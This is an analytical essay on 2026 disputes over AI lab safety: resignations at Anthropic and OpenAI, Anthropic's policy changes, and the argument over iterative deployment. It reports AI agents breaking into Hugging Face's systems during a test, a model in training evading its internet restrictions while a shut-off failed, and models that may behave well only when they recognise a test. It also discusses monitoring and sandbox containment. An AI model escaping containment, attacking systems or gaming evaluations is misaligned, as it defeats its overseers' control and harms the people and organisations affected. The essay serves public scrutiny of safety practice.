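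This is better evidence that readiness is hard to judge than anything OpenAI's leaders offered in 2024, but it does not quite show that the old policy had failed. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, at what it described as a reasonable cost. It feared that the next levels of safeguards would be far more expensive, or impossible for one company to reach.

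The most damaging objection to Karnofsky's defence is about trust. People make binding promises because they may later be tempted to break them. If Anthropic can decide that its old commitments were a mistake before the hardest of them take effect, its next leaders can decide the same about the Roadmap, which isn't even binding. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest it could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, neither of which would depend on what competitors do.

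### Did the critics misread the companies?

A company that says its critics misread its work should be able to name the team or document they got wrong and show what it did. The clearest misreading in these cases came from journalists. One version of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, which survives in a repost, quoted a job advertisement for researchers who make models follow human intent and called Achiam the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team". Ftrain quotes a different opening to the same article, which describes a team that communicated the company's mission to the public and to staff. That description matches Platformer's account.

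OpenAI had closed a team of seven that had a similar name to the group trying to keep its models under control, but a different job. Anyone who read the repost would think it had closed that group. No departing employee made that mistake, so it does little to discredit the company's former employees.

OpenAI's reply about Preparedness was also specific, naming an executive and three areas of research. It corrected a newspaper's word, "disbanded", but did not dispute most of the newspaper's description. OpenAI said that the former Mission Alignment staff were doing similar work, but gave no assignments that would let anyone check.

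At Anthropic, the dispute was over the old promise to pause. Many people took it as binding, and the footnote about competitors shows that they were at least partly wrong. But Anthropic had encouraged that reading. The list of changes at the end of version 3.0 still describes the 2024 policy as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which matches how a reader who missed the footnote would have understood the policy. Williams and Freund say that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

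Nobody at OpenAI said that Brundage had misread anything. That accusation would have been hard to defend, because his final job was to examine the company's readiness and report the gaps to the people in charge. It is more plausible against someone who worked on a single team and criticises the whole company, but OpenAI would still need to show the work that the critic had overlooked. For Mission Alignment, it could start by listing the projects that the seven employees took with them.

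## September 2026: Anthropic staff agree with a colleague who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a day, Anthropic's alignment science lead replied that Coxon was right about the danger. That weekend Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told CNN that he also mostly agreed. Neither man resigned or proposed that Anthropic stop building more capable models, so they had to defend continuing to develop a technology they agreed could be catastrophic.

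### Coxon's charges against each company

Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He had done most of that work at OpenAI and the last few months of it at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced most of his thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press.

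Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first "despite the risk". OpenAI could answer his criticism by taking the danger more seriously, but in his view Anthropic kept racing because it already took the danger seriously.

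Coxon also objected to who was deciding. He called entering the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use at work. He argued that anyone trying to solve alignment quickly should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. He thought the Hugging Face breach had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

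Jan Leike had complained in 2024 about compute and neglected areas of research, but Coxon named no refused request, missing team or skipped test. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Coxon claimed the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure around it, not that it was fake. A budget or a testing log could not refute that claim. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reported that Anthropic's official statement to CBS nevertheless cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

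### Whether he cleared Anthropic of cutting corners

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her, or skip steps in the oversight process.

Coxon had not been in a good position to see carelessness. He had spent four months at Anthropic, or about two if a report cited by paddo is right that he joined in July. He worked on pretraining until a week before he resigned, when he switched to safety research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He could easily have missed a rushed test or a weak security measure, so his remark is only weak evidence that Anthropic had been careful, though he also gave no example of carelessness.

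He left Anthropic with no shares because employees must work there for six months before any vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned shares in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to go easy on that company, but he described its staff less flatteringly than Anthropic's. When the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him in November why he had kept the OpenAI shares, he replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money", as NDTV's *"I Like Money, Bro"* reported. His answer makes it harder to present him as selfless, but it has no bearing on whether the companies are racing.

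### Evan Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and, according to his LinkedIn profile, heads a team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. He wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to."

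Hubinger also wrote that he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Like Hubinger, Coxon was forecasting the danger from systems that nobody has built. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, in an interview quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

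Hubinger confirmed what his colleagues believe. He disagreed, mildly, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, saying it was "trying its best". His admission about the plan matters more. Leike made a similar statement about OpenAI in 2024, but publicly only after resigning, whereas Hubinger was still employed by Anthropic to work on the problem. He is among the people best placed to know whether a plan exists, and he had an obvious reason to keep quiet if one didn't.

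Hubinger's 10% deserves less weight because it is a personal estimate and he gave no calculation for it. His post does not make the estimate conditional on what governments or companies do, so it apparently covers every way the decade might go, including those in which companies slow down. The Free Press Journal, however, presented it as the risk if governments do not regulate more strictly and companies do not slow down together.

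Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without such intervention, but his overall estimate could still be compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%". For example, if Williams thought intervention was 80% likely and would cut the risk to 5%, his overall estimate would be 18%.

### How many of the people who stayed agreed

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction within a few years, and that more senior people tend to be more worried, according to a summary of his reply in Computertrends' Czech report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*. The remark about seniority is his impression, not a survey result. Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, who cites Fortune.

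OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was a time for "extreme caution", and two of its safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

Some of this agreement was already public before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Computertrends described what appears to be the same letter as a call for a managed slowdown, prompted by the Hugging Face breach, and reported several thousand signatories. The count may have grown over the summer.

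Even the lower figure is far more than the four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024, all anonymously. Signing is safer when many others sign, and the signatories were probably still a minority of the companies' employees. But they had objected to the pace without leaving, so an outsider could no longer assume that people who stayed were satisfied with it.

### Amodei agrees "much more than I disagree"

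The weekend after the resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Mint reproduced the remark in *'World has to work together...': Anthropic CEO Amodei backs ex-employee's warning*. Amodei then said that when Coxon left, he had called Anthropic the most responsible player, and that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but criticising an industry that was moving too fast.

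Amodei's reading is generous, since Coxon wrote in the third sentence of the thread that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei did have some grounds for it. Coxon had credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the danger, and he had joined the company because of its reputation for safety. Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) reports that he also believed the leaders of both companies sincerely wanted AI to be safe, and that he blamed competition. But he had accused Anthropic by name. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026), says that Coxon disavowed Amodei's version almost immediately.

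Soares also complained that Amodei had avoided the interviewer's question of whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei answered part of it, objecting that a single percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments do. He said that the chance of something going wrong was very low on the right path, and that it could be higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong path. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* quoted the exchange.

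He has a point, because people can change this risk, unlike the odds on a die. But a conditional answer leaves out which path the industry is on now, which is what a listener most needs to know. Hubinger had addressed that when he said Anthropic was not clearly on track.

The day before the interview aired, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, agreeing on limits to the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, but that pacing did not mean halting training or technical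 progress. paddo contrasted this with Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban. Amodei and Coxon agree on much of the problem but disagree about how drastic the response should be and whether Anthropic should keep racing until others accept it.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Coxon and Amodei describe Anthropic's reasoning in almost the same way. It can be written out as three premises and a conclusion:

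1. Other companies will build superintelligence whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The result will be better if a careful company is among the leaders.
3. Anthropic is careful enough, and its racing does less harm than its care does good.
4. So Anthropic should stay at the frontier, and its staff are justified in helping it to.

People who defend Anthropic usually say less about the third premise, though the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist. Suppose also that an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk to 24%, but that Anthropic's research and example then reduce it by a quarter. The result is 18%, so Anthropic makes the world safer. If the hurry instead raises the risk to 28%, the same reduction leaves it at 21%, slightly worse than without the company. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic adds to the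 hurry or how much its research and example reduce the risk.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The evidence for this premise is good if it means only that Anthropic has capable competitors. In October 2026 Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos model at exploiting software weaknesses (Constantin 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, so a competitor had almost caught up on this one skill in about eight months.

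"Anyway" is harder to establish, because followers can learn from a leader. One way is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei says Anthropic puts a lot of effort into stopping distillation. To the extent that followers rely on it, they would advance more slowly if the strongest models were weaker.

Competitors' plans can also change. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours of its publication, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. An endorsement is easy to give, but Amodei would have little reason to propose an agreement to slow down if he thought competitors would race whatever happened. His proposal fits the weaker premise that they will keep racing until someone arranges a deal.

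China is the harder case, and the newspaper's columnist examined it with a two-player model of the race. In one version, called "Trust", both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Good verification could solve that. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other side sprints to overtake it. The columnist placed Amodei's essay in the second version, because Amodei wants to slow American progress while using export controls on chips to hold China back. In the model, however, the trailing side stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

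A two-player model oversimplifies a race that includes several American companies. The columnist's point about verification is stronger. Amodei compared his proposed speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but only where a government or company lets them in.

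Coxon accepts part of this premise, since he doubts that the world is on track to prevent a global race. But he concludes instead that if the race is this dangerous, people should be willing to sacrifice a lot to stop it before they try to win it.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei's evidence that a careful company improves the outcome comes mostly from his exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The exchange began after somebody leaked a draft federal law on AI safety that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft but promised changes. On 19 October Calvin wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue and listed nine things it had done in the past year that alarmed him. Amodei replied two days later with his own list of nine decisions,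 which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei's list covers:

- supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed;
- filtering questions about biology so strictly that biologists joke about it and competitors use it to win customers;
- offering Mythos-class models only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defence from February to June, until stronger safeguards were in place;
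- calling in June for the government to have power to block the release of a model;
- a public clash with the US Department of War in February 2026;
- supporting limits on chip exports to China against the wishes of business partners;
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks;
- giving 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

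The Mythos delay is the most impressive of these, because outsiders can check when the model went on general sale and a competitor could have used the four months to catch up. Amodei said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that many companies had used the time to secure their systems. But delaying general release would not have stopped Anthropic from using the model in its own research, so the company may have given up more of its lead in sales than in development.

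The biological filters are also a sacrifice. Amodei explained that a filter that catches almost every dangerous question will also block many harmless ones, even after months of work to improve it. He said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

Several items on the list protect people from present models or try to influence governments. None is a method for aligning superintelligence, which Hubinger said the company lacks. They show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. A company would need that willingness to handle superintelligence well, but it would also need to know what to do.

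In August, the month before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had given a similar account of its priorities. After its models broke into real systems during tests, it paused some training and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Moving 150 engineers is a substantial commitment, and better security makes models harder to steal. But reliability and privacy also matter to ordinary customers, and the total does not show how many of the engineers work on problems that would worry Coxon.

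### Calvin's list and the mistakes Amodei admitted

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; $500 billion in compute deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of compute on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for slower progress |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally | The company needed the flexibility |
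| A letter to Congress blaming break-ins by Claude on badly configured tests; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

The first group matters most for the argument about staying. Coxon accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself, and Calvin's first four items are largely what such a race would involve. Amodei called them ordinary business, and so accepted that they were happening. He is right that a frontier company needs chips and compute, and that he should not be accused of breaking a pledge he had not yet made. But contracts on this scale affect what a company can do for years, so they will still be speeding up its research long after he asked the industry to slow down.

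The letter to Congress is the most troubling item in the last group. Anthropic first told lawmakers that the break-ins resulted from how the tests were set up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later withdrew that account. By the week of Coxon's resignation, it was attributing such incidents to the models' own reckless reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal. One argument for having a careful company at the frontier is that it will tell everyone else what it learns there, but Anthropic's first report to the people who could regulate it was wrong.

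The dispute over the bill is less clear. Calvin objected that it would override much of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino as saying the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino also promised to give states a clearer role. A company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a weak bill, either because it expects Congress to reject anything stronger or because a weak bill suits its business.

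Amodei's overall defence was that Anthropic's good decisions "far outweigh" the bad ones. Mowshowitz thought other considerations had partly forced several of the good ones on the company, though he didn't regard any of them as a scheme. Weighing good decisions against bad ones may also be the wrong test. Someone who believes the present race has a one in ten chance of killing everyone will not be reassured that Anthropic makes more responsible decisions than irresponsible ones, unless the responsible ones change the result.

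### Racing to the top and racing to superintelligence

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them under pressure from recruits, customers and the press. When someone joins because of one of these practices, Amodei says, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

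There is some evidence for the effect. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities helped lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and state laws later required similar policies, as even thezvi accepted in a critical review of the policy. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic, also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These concessions are stronger evidence than the same claims from Anthropic would be, because the critic thinks the strategy is "deeply flawed".

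Mowshowitz objected in thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that the company's standards are still far too low to make that worthwhile. Amodei says setting an example is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. By Mowshowitz's account, he also admits that a company can do it from second or joint first place. If so, the strategy justifies staying close to the leaders but not trying to beat them.

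CA23 thinks Anthropic has a more ambitious plan than setting an example. On this view, the company means to race to the most capable AI it can still control, pause there and spend its lead on alignment research, and then use the resulting superintelligence for some decisive act that makes the world safe. CA23 infers this from Anthropic's behaviour, and the company has not published such a plan. The pause is the weak point, because CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

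A month may be enough to repair a known fault, but it is very little time to find a method that researchers have sought for years, unless AI does most of the work and people can check it quickly. If pausing for longer than its lead would let a less careful developer overtake it, Anthropic would face the same choice again four weeks later, when both would have more dangerous models.

Soares accepts he does not know what a decent person should do in Anthropic's position. He argued on 19 November that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to do all they can to change those circumstances. By this standard, Amodei's essay and his support for regulation count in his favour, while the draft bill and the remark about second place count against him.

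### The delay announced on 30 November

Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November 2026, one day after CA23's criticism. He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. He also wanted Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He acknowledged "many mistakes" but said Anthropic's record supported the overall strategy.

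This comes closer to what Coxon asked for than anything Amodei had offered in September, because it slows model development as well as release. If CA23 is right about the lead, the 14 days could use up about half of it or more. The rule sensibly exempts alignment, security and safety research, but Anthropic decides what counts.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, so the news was older than the headlines suggested. The blogger still accepted, based on the filing, that the schedule had changed. Outside evaluators with access to the training schedule could confirm the original date and the actual start.

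Amodei also wrote in the second essay that people could make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Hubinger's September post makes that hard to accept as a description of the current situation. A company can choose better security, longer waits and cleaner training now, but according to Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet know which choices would be enough for superintelligence.

### Whether a researcher should stay

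Even if Anthropic should exist, it does not follow that any particular person should work there. A pretraining researcher makes the models more capable, while an alignment researcher may make them safer. A company short of alignment researchers would lose more when one resigned.

Scott Alexander, a writer who supports a global pause, wrote an essay in favor of staying and against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He thinks a pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so people who care about alignment should prepare for a world in which companies keep racing. In that world, he argues, they would do more good inside the companies, because if they all resigned, the remaining staff would be the ones who worry least. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs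 a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign and raise the alarm plainly have an effect.

The events of September support both of them. Coxon's thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, which an internal memo could not have done. But his account became much harder to dismiss when Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, and they could do so from inside the company only because they had stayed. Their example is a better argument for staying than Amodei's list, provided employees keep saying such things and can do so safely.

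Coxon has become less certain about resigning. "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," he told Reich at Stanford in November. He had not been convinced that he would have less impact as a safety researcher inside a company, and he said he might go back.

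## October 2026: David Robinson and the case for learning from deployment

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned at the start of October 2026. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in which he conceded that such resignations had become a cliché. He objected to iterative deployment, the method by which OpenAI hopes to make its models safe, whereas Coxon had objected a month earlier to the race between companies.

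### What his job let him see

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* described him as the link between the teams that built the models and the outsiders who wanted to understand them, and noted that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist.

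Robinson's reports covered what other teams had tested and found, so OpenAI could not easily reply that he had seen only a small part of its work. He was well placed to notice whether the work was rushed, but less able to judge whether alignment research will succeed, since he had to rely on what researchers told him.

According to Talking Points Memo, Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 doubting both the industry's grand promises and the predictions of doom, but decided while working there that he could not rule out a catastrophe. The writer also wondered whether three years at the company had led him to absorb his colleagues' assumptions.

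According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), Robinson told the podcast host Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them. Some of those warnings were his own work. A company can publish a safety report warning that a model is dangerous without being obliged to delay the model.

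### Why he thinks trial and error has run its course

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview, Robinson said iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person usually reads it before anything happens, and the company can correct the next version. An agent takes actions itself, so it may do damage before anyone reads its output.

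He argued in the essay that a company using this method has accepted that some problems will get through, so failures will happen from time to time, and each can do more harm as the models become more capable. His last step, as summarised by the Israeli newspaper Globes in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, was that the company may not get another attempt after a sufficiently serious failure. Robinson concluded that developers need "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, an excerpt from Bloomberg's report.

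He could cite one of OpenAI's own directors in support. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September and sits on its safety and security committee. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that Christiano wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities carried a real risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Because Christiano is a director who helps oversee safety, OpenAI can hardly dismiss that risk as a critic's exaggeration.

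Robinson could also point to two recent incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI mistakenly let loose a group of agents during testing, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI tightened its security, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model off automatically, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Wallstreetcn, in an article with a sensational tone, added that someone manually stopped the training run two and a half hours after the alert.

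Robinson called the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry" and noted that Anthropic had admitted it accidentally switched off some of its safeguards through wrong settings. A wrong setting and a shut-off that does not work are ordinary engineering faults, so they support his claim about carelessness better than his claim about machines that might outwit everyone.

In comments quoted by Mint, he said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before companies build systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need "new science" to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is looking.

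OpenAI could meet the first demand by hiring people. The second is much bigger than Robinson's talk of culture suggests, because OpenAI would have to stop building more capable models until researchers made a discovery, which can't be scheduled.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. According to Mint, the company wanted the monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

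Hubinger had answered Coxon in public, but no named colleague appears to have answered Robinson. That silence is not good evidence that his colleagues disagreed with him. Infobae reported that hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

The statement is stronger than anything OpenAI's leaders said in 2024, because the company had recently done what the spokesperson described. In the last week of September it shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models and notified more than 100 organisations about activity by rogue agents, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. Readers had to take Altman and Brockman's word in May 2024 that safety work could delay releases, but by October 2026 it had delayed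 one.

But Robinson had said that OpenAI's method guarantees failures, and pausing after a failure is part of that method. The spokesperson's only direct answer to him was the claim that OpenAI keeps its models within what it can manage. The July breach is evidence against that claim, because OpenAI was then running agents it could not contain. The spokesperson used the present tense, though, so the company could say it has learned since.

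The claim creates another problem for OpenAI. To keep its next model within what it can safely manage, the company has to estimate in advance how capable the model will be and how much its safeguards can handle. It therefore cannot consistently tell critics that nobody can judge readiness before the system exists.

### The case for waiting to judge

There is still a serious argument that such judgements come too early, though OpenAI's press statements don't convey its strength. The company made the argument most fully in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, and Altman and Brockman made a similar point when they remarked that no proven playbook exists.

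The case for learning from deployment begins with the claim that nobody can predict how a future model will fail. Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour directly, and they find out much of what it does by running it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said companies deliberately train agents to be persistent, so an agent that meets an obstacle may try "creative and undesirable workarounds". A company that designs its safeguards around failures it has imagined could spend years preparing for the wrong failures.

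If so, the useful evidence has to come from real systems, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. Robinson himself gave another reason to value real use. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he warned that the latest models may behave well in an alignment test only because they recognise that it is a test.

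The argument also depends on safeguards improving faster than harm grows. When they do, early failures teach the company lessons while doing little harm, and it reaches the dangerous systems with years of practice and safeguards that have held up in real use. A rival that stopped to plan on paper would reach them with safeguards that had never faced a real attack. On this view, someone who says in 2026 that OpenAI is unprepared for the systems of 2028 is judging its preparation too early.

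Toner's account weakens the first claim. She described the incidents as something the industry had "expected for a long time in theory" and was now seeing in practice. Researchers had foreseen this kind of failure, though not when or how it would happen. That is enough knowledge to build many safeguards. A developer can build a stronger sandbox, the sealed environment in which it tests a model, without knowing how the model will first try to get out.

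The second claim is right about evidence but does not distinguish running a model from releasing it. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the model that later evaded its internet restrictions was still in training. Iterative deployment was meant to limit harm by controlling which customers got a model and when. It offers much less protection once a model can do damage from its developer's own computers.

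OpenAI could apply the method to models it hasn't yet released, for example by training in smaller steps and restricting what each new model may do inside the company. It seems to have begun doing so, since several of the measures it listed in its reply to Robinson apply before release.

### What a company can find out in advance

Nobody can say before training whether the next model will try to escape its sandbox or recognise that it is being tested. But a company can check its staffing, monitoring, containment and stopping rules now, because they already exist.

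| | What the company can check now | What only the new model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whether someone qualified is on duty at 3 a.m. to investigate an alert | How many alerts the model will set off |
| Monitoring | Whether it notices when an existing model stages an escape | Whether the new model can hide what it is doing |
| Containment | Whether hired hackers can get out of the sandbox | Whether the model finds a route the hackers missed |
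| Stopping rules | Whether an alert really halts training, and who may restart it | Whether the rules cover what the model does |

The checks in the middle column can only prove that a company is unready. If the hired hackers get out of the sandbox, it isn't good enough, but if they fail, a model that is more skilled or tries for longer may still get out.

OpenAI's argument is therefore only partly right. Nobody can certify today that a company is prepared for a system that does not exist, but someone with access to the company could find out that it is unprepared. Most of the departing staff claimed only that their company was unprepared. Leike, for example, could say that his team was short of compute without knowing how a superintelligence would behave.

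The shut-off that failed belongs in the middle column. Whether an alert halts a training run doesn't depend on the model's goals, so engineers could test the shut-off on an older model by deliberately triggering an alert. OpenAI may have done this, and the fault may have appeared later. But if Wallstreetcn's figure of two and a half hours is right, the human backup was also slow, and a drill could have revealed that too.

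### When damage grows faster than failures become rarer

Whether safeguards outpace harm depends on how fast each grows, so the claim that they can may be true for one company and false for another. Suppose a hypothetical developer releases five generations of agents. The first generation fails 16 times, and each failure costs $1 million. The developer studies every failure and halves the number of failures with each new generation. But the agents also become more capable, so the damage from a single failure triples each generation.

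| Generation | Failures | Damage per failure | Total damage | Total if failures fell by three-quarters each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $1 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| 2 | 8 | $3 million | $24 million | $12 million |
| 3 | 4 | $9 million | $36 million | $9 million |
| 4 | 2 | $27 million | $54 million | $6.8 million |
| 5 | 1 | $81 million | $81 million | $5.1 million |

By the fifth generation, the developer could truthfully say it had cut failures by 94%, even though total damage would be five times its starting level.

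Total damage is the number of failures times the damage per failure. If the number of failures halves and the damage per failure triples, the total grows by half each generation (½ × 3 = 1.5). In the last column, the number of failures falls to a quarter each generation, so the total shrinks by a quarter (¼ × 3 = 0.75). When damage per failure triples, the number of failures has to fall by more than two-thirds for the total to shrink.

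OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figures an outsider would need to work out either rate. The incidents of 2026 were plainly worse than a chatbot's bad answers, as one would expect if Robinson is right. But there were too few to establish a trend, and better monitoring also uncovers failures that a company would once have missed. The notices to more than 100 organisations could mean that agents were misbehaving more, that OpenAI was looking harder, or both.

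The table also leaves out any failure that the invented developer could not recover from. The developer improves because it survives each failure and studies it. Robinson was most worried about an irreversible loss of control, and said the harm would be far greater "than the harm from any single meltdown", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Nobody could use that failure to make the next generation safer, so a developer would have to make it very unlikely from the beginning, even if it kept learning about smaller faults by trial and error.

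How much this matters depends on how likely such a failure is. On the day Robinson's essay appeared, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in Time that he saw about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Critics who call such figures unscientific have a point, because nobody can verify them. But the same objection applies to an estimate of 0.1%, and a company that relies on trial and error is acting as if the chance were small.

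### Whether the pauses leave time to learn

Both sides can cite the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence. OpenAI found a problem in testing before release and gave up the launch because of it. Toner thought taking more time was a good decision, but said OpenAI had believed it was prepared for this model and then was no longer sure. The company had overestimated its readiness, and corrected the mistake after building the model but before releasing it.

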